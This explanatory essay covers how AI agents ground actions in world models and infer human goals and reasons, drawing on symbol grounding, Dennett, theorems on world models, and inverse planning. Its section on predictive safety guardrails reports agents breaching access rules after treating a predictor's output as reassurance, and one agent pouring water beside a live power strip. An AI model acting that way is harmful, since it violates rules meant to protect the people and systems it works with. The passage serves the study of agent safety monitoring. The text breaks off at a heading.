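# Grounding an AI agent's actions in a world model to infer human goals and reasons: prospects and limits

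## What an agent, a world model, a goal and a reason are

An AI agent is a computer program that acts by outputting symbols, such as a command to a robot arm, a call to another program, or a sentence to a person. Grounding its actions in a world model means reliably connecting those symbols to a prediction of their effects. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, build on that connection so that an agent can infer what people are trying to achieve and why, and act accordingly.

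*Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman who is tidying a room. She puts several books into a box, then asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot must respond with a command, but her sentence does not determine which one. A system that only translates words into movements can drive to the sofa but cannot determine which object to pick up. A robot with a record of the books going into the box can infer that she means to store all the books there, check whether any are left on the sofa, and hand her one.

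To choose well, the robot needs to know what each available command will do, what the woman wants, and why she wants it. Wan and colleagues divide her wants into levels. Her overall plan might be to organise the bedroom. Her subgoal within that plan is to get all the books into the box, and the robot's task, which follows from the subgoal, is to get a particular book into her hands. The robot can't observe any of these directly. It can observe only the state of the room, her past actions and her sentence, which is vague because speakers assume shared background and use few words.

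That scheme covers the plan but not the reason behind it, which can also matter. If she is clearing the room for painters, every book on the sofa belongs in the box, but if she is giving her books away, a good helper leaves out the one with a library stamp. Her words and movements up to that point could be the same in both cases.

### Policy, world model, reward function, planner

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions: representing the surroundings, having goals, expecting results, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all of this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum that learns the map of a room both count as low-grade agents. A grain of sand carried by a current does not, even if it follows the same path as the larva. Today's AI agents rank well above the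 vacuum, but people still set most of these agents' goals, as a passenger gives a driverless car its destination.

A policy is the rule an agent, human or artificial, uses to pick an action in each situation. The rule may involve chance. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions.

A world model is an agent's internal or attached model that predicts what follows from each available action. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, distinguishes two senses of the term. An agent can run an explicit world model forward, step by step, to simulate a future before acting. An implicit world model consists of predictive regularities that a trained network has learned, with no separate component that can be run on its own. On Oh's account, world models are attractive because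 they keep knowledge of how things work separate from any particular task, so an agent can change its goal and keep the same model.

A reward function states a goal formally by giving each state or action a number for how good it is. Writing one down is hard. A driver trades off several factors, including distance from the car ahead, the kerb and pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could specify how much weight to give each factor.

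A planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. In robotics the word usually refers to route-finding software, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses it more broadly, so that a person's planner includes their biases and mistakes. For example, two people may want their books in a box equally strongly. One works steadily, while the other stops to read a page of every second book and still has half of them on the floor by evening. They have the same reward function but behave differently because their planners differ.

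Most work on inferring goals is based on a Markov decision process without a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Armstrong and Mindermann write this process as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, ŝ⟩ and also call it a world-model. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and ŝ is the starting state. T is the transition function, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

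A two-state version of the sofa case fits in a small table. The robot has two commands, "pass" and "wait", and the book starts on the sofa.

| Present state | Command | Probability that the book is next on the sofa | Probability that the book is next in her hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book on sofa | pass | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Book on sofa | wait | 1 | 0 |
| Book in hand | pass | 0 | 1 |
| Book in hand | wait | 0 | 1 |

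The gripper slips one time in ten, so a single "pass" succeeds with probability 0.9, and a second attempt after a slip raises the chance of success to 0.99. These predictions don't determine which command to choose. If a reward function gives 1 to "book in hand" and 0 to "book on sofa", a planner that always picks the action with the highest expected reward will choose "pass" while the book is on the sofa. If the two numbers are swapped, because by "that" she meant a cushion and she wants the book left where it is, the same planner chooses "wait". The table is the same in both cases, so someone could verify every probability in it and still not learn which reward function is hers.

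The table, like larger models, is also limited to the distinctions that a person or a training process has built into its states. It records the book's position but not its owner, so a robot that plans with it cannot treat a library book differently from any other book.

### The symbol grounding problem

A reader who has seen sofas and books understands the labels in the table, but to a program they are strings of characters. Replacing "pass" with "x17" throughout would not change the program's calculations. What makes the string "pass" stand for handing over a book?

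Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, illustrated the difficulty with someone who has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every unknown word is defined by other unknown words, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Codebreakers have managed something like this with ancient scripts, but they could draw on a first language and experience of the world. In Harnad's harder version, the learner has no first language. He thought this version was impossible, and that it better resembled the situation of a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape. Any interpretation of the program's symbols comes from people.

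*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014) later found that about 10 per cent of a dictionary's words form a "kernel" that is enough to define all the others. Within the kernel are much smaller sets, each about 1 per cent of the dictionary, from which a reader could learn every remaining word by definition alone. There are a great many such sets, so no particular list of words is privileged. Definitions can therefore supply the meanings of most words, but a small remainder must get their meaning in some other way.

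Harnad proposed grounding symbols in perception. To tell two horses apart, a creature needs something like a copy of the shapes they project onto its senses. To call something a horse, it also needs a detector for the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse with them. The names of such categories would be the elementary symbols, and the other symbols would be defined from them in strings of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". He rejected the reply that a symbol system only needs to be connected to the world "in the right way", because finding the right way is nearly the whole problem.

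Researchers disagree about how far the worry extends to current AI. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad directed it only at symbolic AI and expected a hybrid with neural networks to solve it. In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, Trott considers language models trained only on text to be close to the dictionary learner's position, because they represent a word by its statistical relations to other words. He sets aside models that also learn from images, video or simulated physics.

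To act, an agent needs grounding, in the sense of a dependable connection between each symbol it uses and the thing or outcome in the world that the symbol stands for. It doesn't need a full theory of meaning. When a robot outputs "pass book 0", book 0 should be the book that moves. A world model doesn't guarantee this connection by itself. It helps when sensors or results can show that its predictions are wrong, but not if it only maps strings to other strings, as a dictionary does.

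Grounding also comes in degrees. The richer a system's connections to the world, the fewer things its internal states could be about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this in *True Believers* (1981) with a thermostat whose internal state concerns a particular boiler only because somebody attached it to that boiler. If it were attached to a water tank instead, it would regulate the water. But if the device also had an eye that could pick out shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel and check the weather stripping, it would be hard to find another job that it fit.

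### Why a goal is a description

Even if the robot's symbols work as they should and its predictions are good, it still has to find the woman's goal, so it matters what kind of thing a goal is. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer taking the physical stance uses the system's material and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that the system will do what it was built to do, which is how people predict an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer taking the intentional stance explains and predicts the system's behavior by treating it as rational, with beliefs and goals. The observer works out what the system ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. An observer who applies this method to the woman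 with the box would predict that she will put the next book in as well.

A goal in this sense differs from a physical quantity such as electric charge. A physicist can measure a particle's charge without assuming that the particle has a purpose. Nobody can detect the goal "wants the books in the box" that way, because countless arrangements of muscles and nerve cells would fit that description equally well. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. They miss a real pattern if they do not see that a different phone call, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

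*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy. Suppose a picture of 900 dots alternates between black and white in blocks of ten, with some errors. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If sending the rule and a list of the exceptions takes fewer, the pattern is in the data, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Dennett likens beliefs to centres of gravity, which no instrument can detect as objects but which are useful in calculations. Goals are similar, since "she is storing the books" compresses a long record of arm movements, even if she put a magazine in the box by mistake.

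The essay *The AI is the model* argues that, as a result, an AI agent's world model built for the best possible prediction may describe the world in terms that cannot express a person's wants. A person's desire to go to the gym exists only at a level of description that includes "going" and "gym", and is not a desire for a particular arrangement of atoms. The agent therefore has to model the person's concepts as well as the person. In the robot's case, these would be "book", "box" and "tidy" as the woman uses them.

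Anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it then predicts well is a matter of fact, so goals are not arbitrary. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilised world. This description fits the lectern's behaviour perfectly but doesn't help predict it, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put.

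However, the stance depends on the observer's assumptions about which beliefs and desires a system *ought* to have, because those are the ones its rules attribute. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of one person might work equally well, but considers this possibility negligible in practice for creatures as complex as human beings. His judgement is about ordinary life, where the observer is usually another human being with much the same basic desires.

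Commenting on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that a good fit to past behaviour does not explain why the fit should continue in circumstances nobody has observed. jbkjr agreed that explaining this requires further assumptions about the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Shah had AI systems in mind, but the point applies equally to people. "She wants the books in the box" may predict a whole morning of tidying without telling us what she will want when the box is full.

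### Goals and reasons

A goal is what someone seeks, such as having all the books in the box. A reason is what counts in favor of seeking it, or what explains why the person seeks it, such as the painters' arrival tomorrow.

The same thing can be both a goal and a reason. If a woman is packing books into a box, clearing the floor may be her goal, and it is also her answer when somebody asks why she is packing them. Dennett observes that such "Why?" questions normally end at desires such as comfort, food or the absence of pain, which nobody expects her to justify further. Earlier answers may instead name a fact that isn't one of her goals, such as that the painters are coming, or something she falsely believes. Because people can act on false beliefs, philosophers distinguish the consideration that moved a person from the one that really counts in favour of the act.

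The chain from the robot's command to the woman's purpose thus runs through symbol, consequence, goal and reason. Each link can fail separately. The robot may understand her perfectly but issue a command that refers to the wrong object, and so hand her a cushion. It may predict the result of every command correctly but think she is clearing the sofa to sit down. Or it may correctly infer that she wants the books in the box but miss that she is giving them away, and hand her one that belongs to the library.

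## Whether an agent's symbols are tied to what its actions do

Calling a robot "grounded" can mean that its symbol "book 0" refers to a particular book, that it can predict what "pass book 0" will do, or that the prediction affects which command it issues. A robot can meet only some of these conditions. For example, it might identify the right book and correctly predict that pulling it out will topple the pile, but still pull it out because the prediction doesn't affect its choice of command.

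The same applies to language agents, in which a language model chooses the actions and other software carries them out.

### Reference

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text probably cannot learn what words mean. Gubelmann (2024) sets out their argument in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* in order to dispute it. Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They argue that understanding meaning also requires a mapping from words to things in the world, and that training text does not reveal this mapping because it contains only form. They equate this problem with the one facing Harnad's dictionary learner.

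Their thought experiment involves two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and talking by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. On some topics, it can pass for B. Then a bear attacks A, who begs for advice on using a couple of sticks for defence. Bender and Koller think the octopus would now give itself away, because it has never connected the word "stick" with the objects it refers to.

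Gubelmann cites a reply by Sahlgren and Carlsson, who point out that very few people could give useful advice about the bear either, and nobody concludes that the rest don't understand English. He also adds two more islanders to the story, who have become expert at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could advise A well without ever having touched a stick, because it would have the text on the right subject that the original octopus lacked.

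Someone who still denies that this octopus understands "stick" is no longer pointing to anything it fails to do. Gubelmann concludes that the remaining worry is philosophical and depends on a theory he rejects, in which words have meaning because they correspond to things. In his view, words get their meaning from shared norms about correct use.

Other replies in his survey concede more to Bender and Koller. Piantadosi and Hill separate meaning from reference, and argue that a model can learn a word's meaning from its role among other words. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words refer to things because the people who wrote the training text used those words to talk about things. *The Vector Grounding Problem* accepts that the grounding problem applies to language models but holds that further training on human feedback can solve it, since this lets people's contact with the world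 influence the model.

The improved octopus is weaker evidence about agents that have to act than it seems. The octopus can give good general advice about sticks, but nothing in the story shows that it could pick out the stick lying by A's left foot. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) restate Bender and Koller's worry as the claim that learning to predict text does not by itself create a dependable connection between symbols, observations, actions and consequences.

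However, a language agent can rely on more than its text training. If the model outputs a command to delete "report.txt", the operating system deletes the file with that name, whatever the model has learned about reports, because programmers have already fixed what the command refers to. The connection between words like "drafts" or "confidential" and particular files still depends on the model, which must also judge whether "report.txt" is the file the user meant.

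### A behavioural test of reference

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) asks what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in which contexts, rather than whether they are grounded. Observation can help to answer this question. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, a Minoan script that nobody can read. The encyclopaedia is nearly useless on its own, but a short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable, because its author knew about the world. No short key could do this for a book of random symbols, because the key itself would have to contain all the facts.

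Patterns within a text are also evidence about what its words refer to. Suppose a reader suspects that "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and that "snark" means fur. The rabbit becomes more likely if the text nearly always mentions snark with gavagai, and the meal becomes more likely if it never does. So text carries some of the information that Bender and Koller thought it lacked, although it may leave several interpretations open.

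Armstrong, an alignment researcher, later proposed a test. An agent's symbol is grounded if the agent's model of that symbol is reliable enough, across a wide variety of environments, for an observer to use it as evidence about what the symbol refers to. He compares a digital thermometer with a meteorologist trying to measure a room's temperature. Normally both give the right answer. If somebody puts the thermometer in the sun or in a fridge, or its power fails and it flashes 99.99, the reading is wrong and the thermometer can't correct the error. The meteorologist can move the thermometer, repair it, allow for the sunlight or find another way to measure, so the meteorologist's estimate remains good evidence even when the thermometer's reading is wrong.

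The test refers to the agent's *model* of the symbol because an agent can understand a symbol and still use it carelessly. When the meteorologist is off duty and someone asks the temperature, the answer may be a careless guess that is several degrees out. The guess is poor evidence, but the meteorologist still understands temperature and knows what sunlight does to a thermometer. An observer can either ask how accurate the estimate would be if the meteorologist cared, or look directly at what the meteorologist knows about how temperature behaves.

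A symbol can pass the test for one thing but not for another. A language model may predict how the words "snow" and "cold" go together better than any human can, and so have a good model of writing about weather. That is different from understanding how snow affects the temperature, as a meteorologist does, or how the weather affects what people write, which a journalist might understand best.

The test leaves some room for judgement. If a trusted friend lies to the meteorologist about heat, and the meteorologist replaces a good estimate with a bad one, an observer could call this either a lack of understanding or a reasonable mistake. The test also can't distinguish between meanings that have matched in every case so far. Armstrong gives the example of someone who has seen only white rabbits. Their word "rabbit" might mean "white rabbit", or it might mean a rabbit of any colour while they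 also believe that all rabbits are white. Similarly, if a robot has handled only hardbacks, its behaviour will not show whether "book" means "hardback" or any book until it encounters a paperback.

### Why a capable agent must be able to predict

The meteorologist can allow for sunlight on the thermometer because they know how it affects the reading. Armstrong doubted in 2020 that training on text would give a language model such knowledge. He argued that if a simple model of how people write is good enough to predict text, training creates no pressure to learn physics, and he therefore forecast that such models would level off at about human ability. That forecast has not held, but the question of what an agent has to learn to succeed still matters.

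In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy. The proof does not depend on the agent's design or training. It counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model.

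The theorem assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process without a reward function, like the example of the book on the sofa. There must be finitely many states and at least two actions, the transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and some sequence of actions must lead from any state to any other. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. The book example does not qualify, because once the book is in the woman's hand, no action returns it to the sofa. It would qualify with a third command, "put back", that does so.

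A goal in this setting is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must achieve each sub-goal in a sequence now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so "go to the kitchen, then come back to the sofa" has depth two. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

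Let P be the true probability of some transition, and P̂ the estimate that an observer recovers from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues proved that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The robot's gripper succeeds with probability 0.9. If δ is 0.1 and the robot can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate of that probability is off by at most about 0.045. If δ is 0.5, the limit rises only to 0.06. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have learned an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals.

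In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the observer wants to know how often "pass" succeeds but can see only which commands the robot chooses. The observer gives the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can start with "wait" and then succeed in *at most* r of ten attempts to pass the book, or start with "put back" and then succeed in *more than* r of ten. The robot cannot control how many attempts succeed, so its best strategy is to bet on the more likely outcome, and its first command reveals its bet. The observer repeats this for different values of r. With a gripper that succeeds 90% of the time, the chances are as follows.

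| r | Chance of at most r successes in ten | Chance of more than r | Better opening command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | put back |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | put back |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | wait |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | wait |

A perfect agent changes its bet when r reaches 9. It would change at exactly that point only if the success rate were between about 0.84 and 0.93, and more attempts would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may change a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Either way, the observer has learned how well the gripper works without watching it, so the information must be in the robot's policy.

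Agents that pursue only immediate results are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned the probabilities. To get the book into the woman's hand at the next step, the robot needs to know only that "pass" is more likely to work than "wait", not whether "pass" works 90 per cent of the time or 20 per cent.

Richens and colleagues also tried their method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The models the method recovered were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

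Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The extension even covers an agent to which every state looks the same. Such an agent can still work out which bet is more likely to succeed, and it can achieve a goal without knowing it, because the goals concern the true state of the world. If they concerned only what the agent observes, Cifuentes notes, a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world. Real agents may often be in that position, since the people who train them can reward only results they can check.

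### What the theorem leaves out

Rare events can be missing from the model. Suppose the gripper tears a page once in a thousand passes. For a robot with a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the theorem allows an error of about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of a tear. The robot could meet the conditions of the theorem and have learned nothing about torn pages. This isn't always a defect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. But a torn page may matter a great deal to the woman, even if tears are rare.

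The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanging environment, whereas Armstrong's test requires reliability across many environments, which takes more knowledge. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve every goal in its own environment without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. It needs that knowledge to adapt when the environment changes. For example, in a room where the thermometer always works, an agent can plan well without knowing whether the temperature causes the reading or the reading causes the temperature. It needs to know once somebody puts the thermometer in the sun, because the reading then stops matching the room's temperature.

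The theorem also doesn't concern what anybody wants. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two others. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that recover a reward function from observed behaviour, derives the goal from an environment and a policy. Their own method derives the environment from a policy and its given goals. An observer might use it to extract the probability that the woman will frown if the robot hands her a library book, but that number, like those in the sofa table, doesn't determine what the robot should aim for.

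### How well language models predict

Measuring how well existing language agents predict takes experiments as well as the theorem. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a history and an action and asked them to predict what would happen next in five text-based environments. A household simulator, a set of science experiments and a text adventure have fairly strict rules, while a shopping site and a collection of software tools are more open-ended. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the true response.

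Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65 per cent of the time in the household and 57 per cent of the time in the science experiments. Three examples raised these scores to 77 and 73 per cent, but its score on the shopping site fell from 59 to 57 per cent. Training on records of actions and their results helped much more. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored over 98 per cent in both the household and the science experiments, 79 per cent on the shopping site and 49 per cent with the software tools.

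Small errors can add up over a long plan. To measure this, Li and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained model's predictions, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by that of agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. The ratio averaged 96 per cent for household tasks but was only 67 per cent for the shopping site, largely because the model could not predict what a search would return. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

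The model also predicted less well for agents that behaved differently from the ones in its training records. In the science experiments, plans by the weaker agent GPT-4o-mini did only 49 per cent as well when replayed. This rose to 81 per cent after the researchers trained the model on records from a mix of agents. A helper that has learned to predict the results of sensible actions may face a similar problem when it works with someone who does odd things.

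Predicting harm is harder still. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models could identify actions that would break a safety rule, using recorded runs of office work on a computer and of simulated household tasks. The models judged either the current action or a later one, up to five actions ahead in the office runs and two in the household runs. Many had good overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen when most actions are safe. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95 per cent accurate but finds none of the risky ones. Several models missed many more risks in later actions than in the current one, although the decline was not steady and a few improved again at longer range.

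### Whether agents use what they predict

Richens and colleagues proved that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, but they note that they did not prove the agent plans with it. Several experiments have examined whether language agents make good use of the predictions they have.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out an action in a simulator before taking it. The tasks included crossing a grid without falling into holes, pushing boxes into place and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate, and an agent that used them well should have done no worse than without them. On average across four tasks, six of the nine models did worse. Llama-4-Maverick's success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent, while GPT-5's rose from 47 to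 48 per cent.

Some models rarely used the simulator, such as GPT-5, which used it in about a fifth of its attempts. But Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of its attempts, and its success fell the most. Some agents got stuck in loops, making new plans after every simulation without making progress. Others simulated a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing several possibilities. When Qian and colleagues made simulation compulsory, average success fell further. Attempts with more simulations also tended to go worse, but that could be because agents simulate more when they are already confused.

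Li and colleagues had better results with a narrower use. On their shopping site, buying an item ends the task and can't be undone, so they had agents simulate the purchase first and buy only if the world model predicted success. All seven agents they tested improved. With up to two such checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18 to 33 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61 to 62 per cent. Li and colleagues had decided in advance when to simulate and how to use the result, whereas Qian and colleagues had left both decisions to the agents, which made them badly.

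Zhao and colleagues compared both arrangements with a baseline in which the agent received no outside prediction. In the optional setting, the agent could query a predictor about the risks of an action and was free to ignore the answer. In the enforced setting, the predictor checked actions before the agent carried them out, and the agent had to revise any that the predictor rated too risky. The same language model normally served as both agent and predictor. For office work, they scored each agent out of 100 on how well it followed the rules about permissions and private information, and on how much of the task it completed.

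| Language model | Safety, baseline | Safety, optional | Safety, enforced | Completion, baseline | Completion, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforced checks improved safety in office work for all four models, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less. This pattern did not appear in household tasks, where the share of attempts confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini, fell from 28 to 21 per cent for GLM, and changed little for the other two.

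The predictions may not have caused the smaller differences. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's share of safe successes was 22 per cent with the optional predictor and 27.5 per cent in the baseline, even though it never consulted the predictor. This 5.5-point difference might be due to chance, or the offer of a predictor might have changed the model's behaviour. The effect of optional predictions on office safety was smaller than 5.5 points for every model.

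In office work, the agents changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations with the predictor, but corrections from unsafe to safe were at most 20 per cent for any model. To test whether a prediction's content mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered it in the enforced setting. In one version, they replaced the predictor's explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contained several folders. Qwen's safety score was 88.6, slightly higher than with the real explanation, but its completion score dropped from 82.4 to 71.9.

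Zhao and colleagues correctly conclude that safety gains can survive corrupted predictions, but in this version and three similar ones they altered only the explanation. They left the predictor's verdict alone, so it kept blocking the same kinds of action. The safety gain therefore didn't depend on the agent learning *why* an action was risky. The explanation may have helped the agent find an acceptable alternative, which would account for the lower completion score. When the researchers reversed the verdict as well, Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1 but its completion score fell to 13.7, and an agent that completes so little has few chances to break a rule. For Gemini, removing, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both scores, so the content seems to have mattered more.

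Better predictions did not solve the problem either. In another version, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Knowing the result of one action did not prevent violations later in the task.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes treated a prediction as reassurance. One agent drafted a compliance report and queried the predictor about filing it. The predictor's output showed no risk, the agent filed the report unchanged, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. However, such written reasoning may not reveal what drives a model's choices.

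### Which demands current agents meet

One of Zhao and colleagues' household tasks shows how reference can succeed while prediction and use both fail. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The predictor blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip first. The agent's command to do so picked out the right object but failed, because the strip could not be switched off in this simulator. The predictor had not predicted this failure. The agent acknowledged it and proposed pouring again. This time the predictor identified the strip as still live but rated the risk at 0.45, below the 0.7 needed to block the action. The agent poured the water and failed both the safety check and the task.

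Reference is the requirement that current language agents meet best, at least for files, tools and labelled objects, because the surrounding software determines what each name refers to. The software does less to determine what words such as "confidential" or "tidy" refer to, so a command based on them can run without error and still affect the wrong things.

They partly meet the demand for prediction. Even small models, when trained on the right records, predict the next step almost perfectly in settings with strict rules. Their predictions are weaker in open-ended settings, and weaker still for harm that appears several actions later, which a helper most needs to predict.

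Agents' use of predictions is the weakest of the three. Accurate simulations often failed to improve agents' choices, and the clearest gains came when other software decided when to check an action and whether to block it. These experiments did not include the strongest models available in late 2026, and GPT-5 improved slightly where most older models did worse, which suggests that better models may make better use of predictions. For now, an agent's ability to predict the result of an action does not show that it will take that result into account.

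## Inferring a goal from actions and words

A world model can help an agent interpret people's actions as well as choose its own. If a robot knows where each street leads, it can treat someone's choice of street as evidence about where they are going. Goal inference means using what someone does and says to work out what they are trying to achieve. Inverse planning is a form of goal inference in which the agent looks for the goal that would make the observed actions a sensible plan.

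### How inverse planning works

Suppose a woman at a junction can go north or east, and a robot needs to infer where she is heading. The robot starts with a list of her possible goals, a café and a library. It then uses its world model, a street map, to find how well each direction serves each goal.

| Direction she takes | Steps then left to the café | Steps then left to the library |
|---|---|---|
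| North | 2 | 6 |
| East | 4 | 4 |

Next, the robot scores her action by asking how likely she would be to take it if she had each goal. This requires an assumption about how people choose. A perfect planner heading for the café would always go north, but real people sometimes take the worse route. Researchers therefore often assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value:

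P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The left-hand side is the probability of the action given the goal, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose β is 1 and the value of a direction is minus the number of steps that remain. If her goal is the café, the value of north is −2 and the value of east is −4, so she goes north with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.88. If her goal is the library, the values are −6 and −4, and the probability that she goes north is 0.12.

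She goes north, and the robot updates its view of her goal by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to that goal before she moved. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot does the multiplication for each goal and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal priors of 0.5, the results are 0.44 for the café and 0.06 for the library, which rescale to 0.88 and 0.12. A second step that favoured the café just as strongly would raise the café's probability to 0.98.

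The robot's conclusion from the same step depends on its priors and on β. If it knows that she goes to the library nine times out of ten, the probability that she is going to the café is only 0.45. If the priors are equal but β is 0.5, so that she chooses less reliably, the probability is 0.73. If β is 0, she chooses at random and the robot learns nothing about her goal from her step.

A better world model also improves goal inference. If roadworks have closed the street to the east, she has to go north whatever her goal is, so both probabilities should stay at 0.5. A robot whose map does not show the roadworks would still give the café 0.88.

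### Comparing the method with human judgement

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in this way. They had set out an early version of the idea in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). In the 2009 study, 16 participants watched a dot move through mazes with three marked places, A, B and C. The researchers told them that each dot was an alien heading for a goal. The animation paused at various points, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal.

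Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for B, because it could have reached B more quickly through the gap. When the wall was solid, the same path did not make B seem less likely. Inverse planning gives the same result, since a long detour is improbable for someone who wants to reach B and has a shortcut.

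Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule that assumes the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a whole path and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. The table shows how closely each method's answers correlated with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Assumption about the goal | Judgements during the movement | Judgements looking back |
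|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| One final goal, possibly with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule did nearly as well as the best version, because on most paths the latest movement points to the goal. It did worse when the latest movement fitted both A and B but the earlier route favoured A. In one such case, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about equal ratings.

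These correlations measure how closely the method agrees with human observers. They do not show that either the people or the method found the right goal, since the dot was only following a path the researchers had chosen.

The experiments also showed that how irrational someone appears depends partly on which goals the observer considers. The version with one fixed goal matched people best at a low β of 0.5, because it had to treat every detour as an error. The versions that allowed a change of goal or a subgoal could explain the same detours as deliberate, and in the first experiment they matched people best with a β of 2 or more.

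### Plans that fail

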